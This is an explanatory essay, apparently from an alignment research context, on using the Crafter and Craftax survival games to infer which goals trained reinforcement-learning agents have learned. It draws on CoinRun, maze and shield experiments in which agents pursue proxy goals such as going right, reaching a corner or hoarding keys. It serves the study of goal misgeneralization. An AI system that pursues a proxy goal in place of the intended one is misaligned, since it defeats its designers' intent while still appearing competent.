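# Crafter and Craftax as test worlds for inferring an agent's goals

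## What Crafter and Craftax are, and what inferring a goal means

Crafter and Craftax are two-dimensional survival games for research on reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The player explores a randomly generated landscape, gathers wood and stone, makes tools, eats, drinks, sleeps and fights monsters. Both games take their theme from Minecraft but are much simpler. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter as a test of many abilities within a single game. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) presented a much faster rewrite of Crafter and a larger, harder game built on the same base.

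Researchers mostly use these games to compare learning algorithms. An experimenter can also train an agent in one of them and then try to work out what goal it has learned, since the agent may end up pursuing something other than the score used to train it.

### How an agent learns from reward

In these games, the agent is a neural network that chooses actions. At each step, it takes in an observation, such as a small picture of the screen, and outputs a probability for every available action. The program draws an action according to these probabilities. The game then advances one step and returns a new observation and a number called the reward. An episode runs from a fresh start until the player dies or reaches a time limit, and its return is the sum of its rewards.

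Training starts from a network that acts more or less at random. The learning algorithm collects many steps of play and adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely in similar situations. A common choice is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which simultaneously trains an actor that picks the actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The actor learns from the critic's estimates. After millions of steps, the experimenter can freeze the weights and watch the agent play without further reward.

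Reward is the number that the training process gives a Crafter agent at each step. A goal is the outcome that best explains and predicts what the trained agent does across situations, including ones it never trained in. A frozen agent sees only a picture, not the reward, so whatever it pursues must come from the dispositions that training left in its weights. Training favors dispositions that earned reward in the situations that came up, but it puts no direct pressure on what the agent would do elsewhere.

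### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it to study how an agent's goal can differ from its reward. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right end, next to a wall, and touching it ended the episode. The game generated a new layout each time, so the agent had to learn to play rather than memorize moves.

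The experimenters then put the coin in random reachable places and tested the trained agent without further training. It generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The website *Goal Misgeneralization*, a companion to separate work on the same phenomenon, shows a second CoinRun experiment with the same outcome: the agent still dodges monsters and obstacles, goes to the end, and collects zero reward when time runs out. (The main videos there are hand-picked, though the site links to random ones too.)

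In the training levels, an agent that wanted the coin would have behaved identically to one that wanted the right-hand end, and would have earned the same reward. Both were candidate goals, meaning goals that fit everything the agent did in training. The reward was sensible, but the CoinRun agent scored badly on it in the new levels. A badly chosen reward causes a different failure, in which the agent scores well while doing something unwanted. Langosco and colleagues call the CoinRun failure goal misgeneralization, which means that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend.

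Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for the failure. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the reward in training but not in the new situation. Meeting both does not guarantee the failure, because the goal the agent learns depends on what the network and the algorithm learn most easily. They expect the agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy rests on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback.

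Small changes to the training worlds can change which goal an agent learns. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in testing, and more randomization increased this further. In the experiment on the companion site, varying the coin's position only within the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to seek the coin wherever it was. So an experimenter who wants to list the goals an agent might have learned needs to know its training worlds in some detail.

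An agent may also score low in a changed world because its skills break down, whatever its goal. It may die or get stuck, and reach neither the coin nor the end. This is called a capability failure. Telling it apart from a different goal matters a great deal in Crafter, where most things worth pursuing take many steps to reach. An agent that never collects iron may not have iron as a goal, or it may be unable to survive long enough to find any.

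### What it means to infer a goal

Langosco and colleagues express the difference between the two failures in probabilities, following earlier work by Orseau and colleagues. Write τ for a trajectory, the record of what happened in an episode. One explanation of τ is that the system acts as an agent pursuing some reward function R, though nobody knows which. The probability of τ on that explanation is a weighted sum over all the possibilities:

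P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R), summed over reward functions R

The rival explanation is that the system is a "device", which follows some fixed rule d and optimizes nothing:

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) · P(d), summed over rules d

A system has misgeneralized its goal if it earns low reward in the new worlds and its trajectories there are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. The experimenter can then use Bayes' rule to infer which goal R the system has from a trajectory τ: P(R | τ) is proportional to P(τ | R) · P(R).

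The calculation is feasible in a very small world. Langosco and colleagues ran it in a gridworld where every accessible square was a possible goal. One policy kept walking to the square where the goal used to be. The agent explanation fitted this policy far better than the device explanation (negative log probabilities of 14.1 and 30, where lower is better), which put the probability that it was an agent at 0.9999. Another policy had memorized a single path and moved at random once off it. Its negative log probabilities were 72 under the agent explanation and 69 under the device explanation, and the probability that it was an agent fell to about 0.07. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not scale, because the sums quickly become intractable in large environments and a sensible prior over goals is hard to write down. The full calculation is therefore unlikely to be practical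 for Crafter.

To infer an agent's goal, the experimenter writes down a manageable number of candidate goals, puts the agent in worlds where those goals lead to different behavior, and keeps the goal that best predicts what the agent does. The result is provisional, because a goal not on the list may fit just as well. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the wall at the end" both explained why the agent ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "go right" was the better explanation.

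The critic's estimate of future reward, by contrast, peaked just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. Two parts of the same trained system had learned different proxies, so inferring the goal from whichever part is easiest to inspect can be misleading.

In this approach, a claim about a goal is a claim about behavior. It does not require the network to represent the goal explicitly or search internally for ways to reach it, and Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate such a search. Some differences between reward functions also don't affect behavior. For example, an agent that maximizes a reward makes the same choices as one that maximizes double that reward, so no test world can distinguish them. By contrast, the ambiguity between the coin and the right-hand end could be resolved by moving the coin.

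### One episode of Crafter

An agent in Crafter could be pursuing many more goals than an agent in CoinRun, which has only one rewarded object. Crafter rewards 22 milestones, and the agent also must stay alive and can explore a map.

Each episode begins in a new world, a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The game generates the terrain using OpenSimplex noise, a function whose values vary smoothly from place to place, so neighboring cells tend to have the same terrain. This produces grassland with forests, lakes with shores, and mountains with caves, ores and lava. The game then randomly places trees in forests and skeletons in caves.

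The agent's only input is a color image of 64 by 64 pixels. Most of the image shows a 9 by 7 window of cells centered on the player, about 1.5% of the map. Below the window are the player's health, its levels of food, water and rest, and its materials and tools. An agent needs some form of memory to find a lake again or to avoid searching the same mountain twice. The game also stores exact coordinates, inventory counts and a full labeled map, which an experimenter can read but the agent cannot.

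At each step the agent chooses one of 17 actions: do nothing, move in one of four directions, interact with whatever is in front of it, sleep, place one of four objects, or make one of six tools. If the agent does not meet an action's requirements, the action has no effect, but the step still passes.

Food, water and rest fall over time. The player restores them by eating cows or ripe plants, drinking from a lake and sleeping. If any of them reaches zero, the player starts to lose health. Otherwise, health slowly regenerates. Zombies roam the grassland, and skeletons in the caves shoot arrows from a distance. At night the view shrinks and fills with noise while more zombies appear, so a player that has not found or built a shelter is in danger. Walking into lava kills the player immediately. The episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

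Meanwhile there is a ladder of tools to climb. Its longest branch runs from wood to diamond:

1. The player collects wood from trees and places a table.
2. Standing near the table, it makes a wood pickaxe, which lets it mine stone and coal.
3. With wood and stone, again near a table, it makes a stone pickaxe, which lets it mine iron.
4. It uses stone to build a furnace.
5. With a table and a furnace both nearby, and wood, coal and iron in its inventory, it makes an iron pickaxe.
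6. The iron pickaxe lets it mine a diamond.

This ordering is part of the achievement tree, which shows how Crafter's 22 achievements depend on one another. An achievement is a milestone that the game rewards the first time the player reaches it in an episode. Seven are for collecting wood, stone, coal, iron, diamond, saplings and water, six are for making pickaxes and swords, and four are for placing a table, a furnace, a stone and a plant. The other five are for eating a cow, eating a ripe plant, defeating a zombie, defeating a skeleton and waking up after sleep. Several achievements depend on no others, so a player can drink or sleep at any point on the way to the diamond. But growing a plant means placing a sapling and coming back to harvest it hundreds of steps later.

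### The reward, exactly

In Crafter, the agent receives a reward of +1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode. It also receives −0.1 for every health point it loses and +0.1 for every health point it regenerates. There is no separate penalty for dying.

The health part turns out to be small. Losses and gains cancel over an episode, so only the difference between starting and final health counts. The player starts with the maximum of 9 points. If it unlocks N achievements and ends with health h, then:

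return = N − 0.1 × (9 − h)

An agent that unlocks seven achievements and then dies gets a return of 7 − 0.9 = 6.1. Hafner points out that rounding the return up to the next whole number always recovers the number of achievements. The highest possible return is 22. Dying directly lowers the return by at most 0.9, which is less than the reward for one achievement, but the agent loses more by missing the achievements it would have unlocked later.

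The first piece of wood in an episode therefore earns a reward of 1 and later pieces earn nothing, but the player needs more wood for the table and for every tool. Wood beyond the first piece is an instrumental subgoal, worth pursuing only because it helps reach something else. Shelter is another. Hafner trained one agent for 50 million steps and watched it dig caves and block the entrances with stones to keep out zombies at night, although there is no achievement for building a shelter. The image does not list the achievements already unlocked. A pickaxe in the inventory shows that the player has made one, but nothing on the screen records whether it has already drunk water, so an agent without memory cannot always tell whether an action will still earn a reward.

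### World seeds and training seeds

Computers produce "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Goal studies in Crafter involve two kinds of seed. The game generates each world from a world seed, which it derives from the episode number and an initial seed supplied by the experimenter, so a single training run passes through a long series of different worlds. A training seed fixes the random choices of one training run, including the network's initial weights, so different training seeds give different agents even with identical rewards and settings. Hafner trained each learning method ten times, each time with a different training seed.

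World seeds and training seeds support different conclusions. Running one agent for a thousand episodes on a thousand world seeds shows how that agent behaves across worlds, but not whether a second training run would have produced an agent with the same goal.

An experimenter can put two agents in the same world by reusing its seed. EnvPool's *Craftax*, the documentation for a C++ reimplementation, confirms that identical seeds and actions reproduce whole episodes. In full Craftax, however, the version that gives the agent an image and the version that gives it a list of numbers can generate different worlds from the same seed.

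### Craftax-Classic and full Craftax

Crafter is written in ordinary Python and runs on a computer's main processor, while the network usually trains on a graphics processor (GPU), so data must move back and forth between the two. Matthews and colleagues rewrote Crafter in JAX, a library that compiles Python code to run on GPUs and similar hardware. Their version, Craftax-Classic, runs thousands of copies of the game in parallel on the same GPU that trains the network, and is up to about 250 times faster than the original.

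Craftax-Classic keeps nearly all of Crafter's rules. It generates terrain with Perlin noise instead of OpenSimplex noise, which produces similar-looking worlds. It also allows at most three zombies, three cows, two skeletons, three arrows and ten growing plants at one time, because JAX must know the size of every array before it compiles the program. Matthews and colleagues report that players of the original rarely meet more creatures than this at once. The differences are slight, but a study that trains an agent in Crafter and tests it in Craftax-Classic still introduces changes unrelated to its question.

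Version numbers matter for the same reason. The developers' page for the *Craftax* package lists faults in earlier releases, some of which affected the reward. Before version 1.6.0, a player that walked into lava in Craftax-Classic did not receive the negative health reward, and other deaths could be penalized more than they should have been. Before 1.5.0, the first sapling a player planted could hardly ever ripen in either game. Before 1.7.0, the numerical observation sometimes showed creatures that were off the screen, and in Craftax-Classic the "interact" action could bring dead creatures back to life. The developers think the reward faults may have caused minor differences in trained agents' behavior. These are negligible for most benchmark work, but someone asking why an agent treats lava oddly would want to know which version it trained on. EnvPool's version copies release 1.6.1, so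 it presumably still has the faults that 1.7.0 repaired.

Full Craftax adds a great deal, much of it from NetHack, an old and notoriously difficult dungeon game. The world has nine floors connected by ladders. The top floor is essentially the Craftax-Classic world, and the floors below include a dungeon, mines, sewers, vaults, realms of fire and ice, and a graveyard with a final boss. The player can make armor, shoot a bow, learn spells, enchant equipment and spend experience points on strength, dexterity or intelligence. Potions come in six colors, and the game reshuffles their effects every episode, so the player has to learn again what each color does.

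| | Crafter | Craftax-Classic | Craftax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floors | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Cells per floor | 64 × 64 | 64 × 64 | 48 × 48 |
| Actions | 17 | 17 | 43 |
| Achievements | 22 | 22 | 65 (67 in the itemized list) |
| Kinds of creature | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| Cells in view | 9 × 7 | 9 × 7 | 11 × 9 |
| Observation | 64 × 64 color image | 63 × 63 color image, or 1,345 numbers | 130 × 110 color image, or 8,268 numbers |
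| Episode limit (steps) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Maximum reward from achievements | 22 | 22 | 226 |

The numerical observations in the last two columns encode the visible cells and the player's status directly, so the network does not have to learn to interpret an image.

Full Craftax keeps the 0.1 reward for each health point but no longer rewards every achievement equally. Matthews and colleagues sort achievements into four tiers, and their itemized list has 25 Basic achievements worth 1 point each, 18 Intermediate worth 3, 15 Advanced worth 5, and 9 Very Advanced worth 8. Their text gives a total of 65 achievements, but the list has 67, and the maximum of 226 points is correct only if all 67 count. All 22 of Crafter's achievements are in the Basic tier. The diamond, which ends the longest branch in Crafter, is worth 1 point in Craftax, while just entering the dungeon is worth 3.

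The designers introduced the reward tiers after early experiments in which every achievement gave a reward of 1. The agents in those experiments learned to stay out of the dungeons because they usually died soon after going down, so the designers raised the rewards for harder achievements to draw them in. The dungeons were probably just too risky for agents of their skill, but an observer who had seen only these early agents might have inferred that their goal was to stay on the surface. An agent trying to avoid the dungeons would have looked the same as one trying to collect rewards where it was safe.

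### What the games were built for

Hafner built Crafter to measure a broad range of abilities, including exploration, memory and generalization to unfamiliar maps, in one training run that needs little compute. Its main statistics are success rates, the share of training episodes in which the agent unlocks each achievement. A summary score, the geometric mean of those rates, gives extra weight to progress on rarely unlocked achievements. According to the game's package page, *Crafter*, researchers should report these figures and not the reward. Researchers therefore evaluate agents on a quantity that the agents did not directly train on, and that is distinct from both the reward and the goal. On the poster for the paper, Hafner writes that the goal of Crafter is to unlock 22 achievements per episode. "Goal" here means the task the designer set, which may differ from what a trained agent pursues.

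Matthews and colleagues built Craftax for a different purpose: research on open-ended learning, in which an agent keeps meeting new challenges and acquiring skills without a fixed end point. They found existing games either too slow for researchers without large computing budgets or too simple to be challenging. The project's website, *The Craftax Benchmark*, presents Craftax-Classic as a starting point for people who already know Crafter, and full Craftax as the harder test.

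Neither game was designed to study goals. Crafter's standard evaluation computes success rates on the training episodes, and Craftax's main benchmark draws its worlds from the same generator used in training. A new map from that generator tests whether an agent can cope with unfamiliar terrain, but it preserves the regularities of training, just as a new CoinRun level with the coin still at the far end would. An agent could unlock every achievement in such worlds and we still couldn't tell what its goal was. To find out, the experimenter has to change one of those regularities, as moving the coin does in CoinRun.

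## Choosing between a minimal gridworld, Crafter or Craftax, and Minecraft

Not every world allows an edit as simple as moving the coin in CoinRun, so an experimenter has to choose a world with the later tests in mind, before training any agent. The options range from mazes of 169 cells to Minecraft, a three-dimensional building game. Five properties matter most:

- Whether anyone can compute the best behavior under each candidate goal. If so, the experimenter knows exactly what a perfect agent with that goal would do in a given world.
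- How many candidate goals are plausible. One well-chosen world may decide between two goals. Deciding between thirty takes many worlds, and the right goal may still be missing from the list.
- How long the agent's plans must be. Long plans contain subgoals, and an agent can come to pursue a subgoal for its own sake.
- How precisely the experimenter can change one feature and leave everything else alone.
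- What a training run costs. A claim about what a kind of training tends to produce needs many runs.

The table below compares the options. Its maze figures come from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for which Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built three small maze games to study how agents learn the wrong goal. The rest of the table draws on Hafner and on Matthews and colleagues.

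| | Minimal maze | Crafter and Craftax | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best behavior under a candidate goal | Computable exactly | Unknown, only estimated from play | Unknown |
| Plausible candidate goals | Two, by design | Dozens, including each achievement, survival and exploration | More still, with no agreed list |
| Length of plans | At most 128 steps | Up to 10,000 steps in Crafter and 100,000 in Craftax | Long, with a fuller version of Crafter's tools and resources |
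| Changing one feature | One cell at a time | Full game state open to editing, but edits have side effects | Harder, in a large 3-D world that needs Java and a window server |
| Cost of one run | 200 million steps in about 40 minutes on one GPU | 1 billion steps in about an hour on one GPU (Craftax) | 1 billion steps in about 87 days |

Minecraft's main drawback is that it is slow. Researchers often run it through MineRL, a software package that lets programs play the game. Matthews and colleagues could not get a learning algorithm to work on MineRL, so they timed random actions instead and measured 133 steps per second at best. The 87-day figure comes from that speed, and learning would add to it. Hafner also objects that there is no settled way to score an agent in Minecraft, and he judged the game too complex for the methods of 2021, though that judgment is now old. Minecraft makes most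 sense when somebody has already trained the agent whose goal is in question, since an experimenter who needs fifty new agents will want something faster.

### When a world distinguishes two goals

In a distinguishing world, pursuing one candidate goal leads to clearly worse results under another. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize this idea. In their simplest game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and in most training mazes the cheese lies in the top left corner. The true goal, which the reward expresses, is to reach the cheese, while the proxy goal is to reach the corner. V(π; θ) is the expected return of a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) in world θ under the true goal, and Ṽ(π; θ) is its expected return under the proxy goal.

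- World θ is non-distinguishing if every policy that maximizes Ṽ in θ also maximizes V.
- World θ is distinguishing by a margin C if at least one policy that maximizes Ṽ has a V more than C below the best possible.

When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the cheese is also the shortest path to the corner, so the maze is non-distinguishing. When the cheese is somewhere else, a mouse can satisfy the proxy goal perfectly by going to the corner and staying there, but it earns no true reward. If the margin C is zero, every maze is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. With a larger margin, some mazes are neither, because pursuing the proxy in them loses only a little reward.

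Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote the definition to determine whether the reward in a world could discourage a mouse from pursuing the corner during training. An experimenter who wants to infer a goal has to use it carefully. If walls seal off the corner but not the cheese, all policies are equally good under the proxy goal, including some that avoid the cheese. The maze therefore counts as distinguishing, but the experimenter can't predict what a corner-seeking mouse would do there. If walls seal off the cheese instead, the maze counts as non-distinguishing because no behavior can earn the reward, but a mouse that runs straight to the corner still provides some evidence of a corner goal. The best worlds for inferring goals are those where each goal has a clear best behavior that scores badly under the other.

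### Why a few distinguishing worlds in training may not be enough

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average return over the training worlds, but in practice it finds one that falls slightly short. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy can stay within this shortfall and still pursue the wrong goal. In their result, returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, α is the share of training worlds that are distinguishing, and ε is the allowed shortfall in average training return. If α is no larger than ε, some policy falls within the allowed shortfall but pursues the proxy goal perfectly in new worlds. If a share β of the new worlds is distinguishing by a margin C, this policy's average return there is more than β × C below the best possible.

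A small example shows why. Say that 1% of training mazes are distinguishing and that the best possible return in every maze is 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner earns 1 when the cheese is there and 0 when it is not, so its average in training is:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

A mouse that always finds the cheese gets an average reward of 1. If training stops when the average reward is within 0.01 of the best, it may produce a mouse that always runs to the corner, which gets 0 in a test where the cheese is never there. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it.

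Their second theorem concerns a different training objective, minimax expected regret. Regret is the best return any policy could get in a world minus the return this policy gets. The objective is to find the policy with the lowest regret when an adversary picks, for each policy, the mix of worlds where its regret is highest. The corner-running mouse now has a regret of 1 instead of 0.01, because the adversary picks only mazes with the cheese elsewhere. They prove that a policy within ε of the minimum has regret of at most ε in any mix of worlds the adversary could have chosen. If ε is 0.01, such a mouse must average at least 0.99 in the test mazes.

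A policy's regret in the test worlds cannot exceed its regret in the worst possible mix. A mouse that sees the whole maze could in principle play every maze perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε everywhere.

Subtracting the best possible return is essential. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that looked only for worlds with low returns, and it mostly found mazes in which the mouse could not reach the cheese. For most training mixes, about 80% of its stored mazes were unsolvable, compared with 18% of the ordinary mazes with cheese in the corner. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary mazes. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so an adversary that measures regret correctly is not rewarded for choosing it.

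The guarantee requires that the adversary can reach distinguishing worlds, that the reward is reliable in them, and that the agent sees the whole world. A Crafter player sees only part of it. Suppose two worlds look identical from the starting point, but the nearest diamond lies to the east in one and to the west in the other. No single policy is best in both, so some regret is unavoidable. In a version of the theorem for partly visible worlds, the permitted loss includes an extra term, the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest achievable regret in the test worlds. If this term is large, the guarantee is weak.

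### What the maze experiments found

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three games, each on a 13 by 13 grid with walls in about a quarter of the cells:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, and the proxy goal is the top left corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the proxy goal is a dish. The cheese and the dish share a cell in non-distinguishing mazes and usually have separate cells in distinguishing ones. Touching either ends the episode.
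- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing ones have 10 keys and 3 chests. A mouse that values keys for themselves makes long detours to collect more than it can use.

The share of distinguishing mazes in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and every agent was tested on 256 distinguishing mazes. All agents learned by PPO. Ordinary training drew mazes at random from the fixed mix. Two other methods approximated the adversary. Robust prioritized level replay stores 4,096 mazes with high estimated regret and trains only on those. ACCEL does the same but also randomly edits the stored mazes, such as by adding a wall, and keeps the edited mazes that have high regret.

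Both methods require the best possible return in a maze. In Cheese in the Corner, this takes a shortest-path calculation. If the cheese is d steps away, the best return is 0.999 to the power d − 1, because later rewards count for slightly less; for 20 steps this gives 0.981. Keys and Chests is harder because the best route depends on the order of collection. With 3 keys and 10 chests, there are 6 orders for the keys, 720 ways to choose and order three chests, and 5 ways to interleave them so that a key always comes before its chest. The program tried all 21,600 combinations. The experimenters also estimated the best return without this calculation, by taking the highest return that any version of the agent had earned in that maze.

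In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the training mazes were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. The regret-based methods generally needed far fewer distinguishing mazes. At 1%, they all avoided the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner, and ACCEL with exact regret avoided it in all three games at every share above zero.

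Poor skills could also have caused the low scores, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored the agents under the proxy goals too, which were never used in training. Agents that missed the cheese were reaching the corner or the dish, and agents in Keys and Chests were carrying more keys. Almost all agents also did well in ordinary mazes. The agents could still navigate, so goal misgeneralization explains the results better than capability failure.

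Longer training helped only somewhat. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing mazes, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. With a smaller share of these mazes, ordinary training still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

The results also depended on how the game presented the dish. The main experiments encoded the dish's position in six layers of the observation and the cheese's in only one, which made the dish easier to learn. When the dish also had one layer, all methods, including ordinary training, were fairly robust. Similarly, an agent trained on Craftax's images might learn a different goal from one trained on its numerical observations.

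Regret-based training still failed in several cases. When distinguishing mazes were very rare, the weaker methods rarely found one to store. When there were none, even ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one. The experimenters also placed the cheese in each of 122 positions in one maze and found that some agents that did well on average failed at certain positions. The worst failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. A mouse rarely opens all three chests by luck when chests are scarce, so the highest recorded return was too low, which made the most useful mazes seem to have little regret.

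Keys and Chests also fits the definition of a distinguishing world less cleanly than Cheese in the Corner, because it adds an instrumental subgoal, collecting keys. Even a mouse that cares only about chests should sometimes collect two keys on one trip, so the difference between good planning and overvaluing keys is a matter of degree. Abdel Sadek and colleagues classified these mazes by counting keys and chests, and describe the classification as approximate.

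### Collecting shields after the monsters are gone

The 2022 paper *Goal Misgeneralization*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, gives an earlier example of an agent pursuing a subgoal after it stops being useful. The agent moves around a small grid with apples, shields and monsters that chase it. The reward is +1 for an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster. A shield earns nothing, but if a monster hits an agent carrying one, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterwards.

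The experimenters trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Trained agents often destroyed all the monsters soon after step 25. The agent then kept collecting shields, and over 100 test episodes it gathered more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. It still shifted partly towards apples, so its behavior fell between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields when there are monsters".

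The agent had received rewards for apples in training and never for shields, so in principle it had the information to tell the two goals apart. But always preferring shields worked well enough in short episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, collected shields only about as often as a random agent once the monsters had gone.

Researchers studying an agent's goals in Crafter should check which situations it encountered in training. An agent that usually dies early has little experience of what comes after its basic needs and tools are secure. If it keeps gathering stone in a test where it already has plenty, the reason may be the same as with the shields.

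### The case for Crafter and Craftax

The shield and key games each contain a single instrumental subgoal. Crafter has a series of nested subgoals leading to the diamond, and an agent could come to overvalue any of them. An experimenter can therefore use Crafter, but not the single-subgoal games, to test whether an agent fixates on early or late steps.

Crafter and Craftax episodes are also long enough that a subgoal can stop being useful well before the end. The maze episodes last at most 128 steps and the shield tests 200. A Crafter player that has made its last tool may have thousands of steps left, and what it does in them is evidence about its goals. In full Craftax, successful runs typically take tens of thousands of steps.

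Another advantage is that different goals draw on the same skills. A player has to stay alive and gather common materials whether it pursues iron, diamonds or a long life. Hafner designed the game so that a player cannot survive by doing nothing, and notes that successful behavior consists of such repeated sub-tasks. An agent with the wrong goal should therefore still look competent, which makes it possible to observe goal misgeneralization.

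Matthews and colleagues saw agents apply their skills selectively in full Craftax. As training went on, their strongest agents defeated zombies in a smaller share of episodes. Zombies live only on the surface, and these agents were leaving for the dungeon, where achievements are worth more. Someone looking only at the falling success rate might have concluded that the agents had lost the skill.

### Nobody can compute the best play in Craftax

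The most serious objection to using Craftax is that nobody can certify that a world there is distinguishing, because the definition compares the best policies under two goals and no known method finds those policies. A maze has at most 169 cells and four moves. Craftax has more than 20,000 cells, over ten times as many actions, creatures that move at random, and an inventory that changes what the player can do next. One of the designers needed about five hours of play to complete every achievement in a single run for the first time, with unlimited time to think before each action. That run shows that a player can earn all the rewards, but not how best to pursue iron, safety or any other candidate goal.

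An experimenter might put extra iron far from the only diamond, expecting an iron-seeking agent to miss the diamond. But the best route to the iron might pass the diamond anyway, or the area around the iron might be so dangerous at night that a good player would avoid it under either goal. In a maze, the experimenter could check for these problems by calculation before the test, but in Craftax they have to rely on judgment and on how imperfect agents play.

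The same gap makes it harder to say that an agent has a goal at all. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues require their examples to include a non-trivial task on which the agent scores close to the best possible. For most candidate goals in Craftax, nobody knows the best possible score.

It also weakens the case for regret-based training. When Matthews and colleagues tried these methods in Craftax, they estimated the best possible return from the agent's own past results, much like the version of ACCEL that failed in Keys and Chests. Only the standard form of prioritized level replay clearly beat ordinary training. They measured reward in normally generated worlds and did not test for goals, so it is unknown whether the benefit found in mazes carries over.

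Edits are less precise in Craftax too. JAX requires the program to hold the entire game state in one object, so an experimenter can change any cell directly. But moving one iron deposit also changes how far the player walks, which creatures it meets and whether it gets home before dark. With the version of ACCEL that swapped cells at random, agents collected diamonds in more than 30% of episodes in the edited worlds the method selected, compared with 7% in ordinary worlds. Matthews and colleagues suspect the selected worlds were easier.

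The objection is strong, but it does not rule out Craftax. A test requires predictions of what a competent agent with a given goal would do, and perfect play may be a poor guide to that because trained agents do not play perfectly. Researchers can get these predictions from known-goal agents, each trained on a single deliberately chosen reward, without proving anything about the best play.

The experimenter can also simplify the task. If the player starts with an iron pickaxe, three steps from a diamond on the left and three steps from iron on the right, the best first moves under each goal are obvious. Such a test doesn't require the long plans that were the reason for choosing Craftax, so a study needs both short tests and tests that run for a whole episode. It also makes sense to try an inference method first in a maze, where the experimenter can check its answers exactly.

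### Depth or variety: the comparison with XLand-MiniGrid

XLand-MiniGrid is another fast gridworld written in JAX, and it can represent a huge range of tasks. Matthews and colleagues call it the work most similar to their own. In their view, Craftax tests deep exploration by giving the agent one very difficult exploration task in many similar worlds, while XLand-MiniGrid tests wide generalization across much simpler worlds with different tasks.

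XLand-MiniGrid is better for testing whether an agent trained on many tasks can recognize what a new one requires. Craftax is better for testing whether one step of a long plan has become a goal in itself. Its worlds are similar, which limits what it can reveal about generalization but helps here. Because the achievement tree is the same in every world, many candidate goals stay correlated through training until an edit separates them. A wide variety of tasks would probably break some of those correlations during training, as the longer episodes did for the shields.

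A deeper world is useful only if agents can reach its later stages. In the 2024 experiments by Matthews and colleagues, no agent made real progress beyond the first dungeon floor of full Craftax, and we can learn little about what an agent would pursue on floors it never reaches. In Craftax-Classic, a simple agent earned about 90% of the maximum reward. Craftax-Classic is therefore the better choice for a first study, because it includes the full progression from wood to diamond and agents can complete most of it.

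## Listing the goals that the achievement reward leaves open

After choosing Craftax-Classic, the experimenter should list the goals that an agent could learn in it. The list has to come before the tests because almost any behavior in Crafter fits some goal, so an experimenter who looks at the behavior first will almost always find one that matches.

An entry is useful only if some behavior would count against it. "The agent likes cows" is too vague, because it could describe an agent that eats cows or one that spares them. "The agent attacks every cow it sees" is better, because walking past a cow would disprove it. Each entry should specify what the agent is after, whether getting it once is enough, and when an agent with that goal would do something else.

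Candidates can come from several places:

- Events that the game rewards: any of the 22 achievements, or any combination of them.
- Means to those events, such as a stock of wood or a position near a table.
- Quantities that tend to rise along with reward in training, such as health, food, time alive or the area explored.
- Objects that are regularly in view when the reward arrives, like the wall next to the coin in CoinRun.
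- Habits that serve no goal at all.

The list should also include habits, which are easy to leave out. An agent may, for example, hardly ever try a particular action. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, show how such a habit can arise. They trained agents in full Craftax and tracked how likely an agent was to choose "descend" when it stood on an open ladder, the only place where that action works. The probability started at 1 in 43, or about 0.023, and fell below 0.0001 within 50 million steps. Training made the action less likely in the places where it does nothing, and because the network uses the same weights in every situation, the action became less likely on ladders too. The agents recovered only after they had been on ladders often enough to relearn the action's value. Until then, an observer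 could have mistaken this habit for the caution of the early Craftax agents that avoided the dungeons.

### Wanting the diamond and wanting everything on the way to it

The achievement tree makes many of the candidate goals hard to tell apart. An agent that wants only a diamond still has to unlock nine other achievements first, from collecting wood to making an iron pickaxe.

The agent could also want any of the first nine achievements for its own sake. There are 2⁹ = 512 ways to choose which of them to add to the diamond, and agents with any of these 512 goals could play exactly the same episode up to the diamond, in which case their success rates would also be the same.

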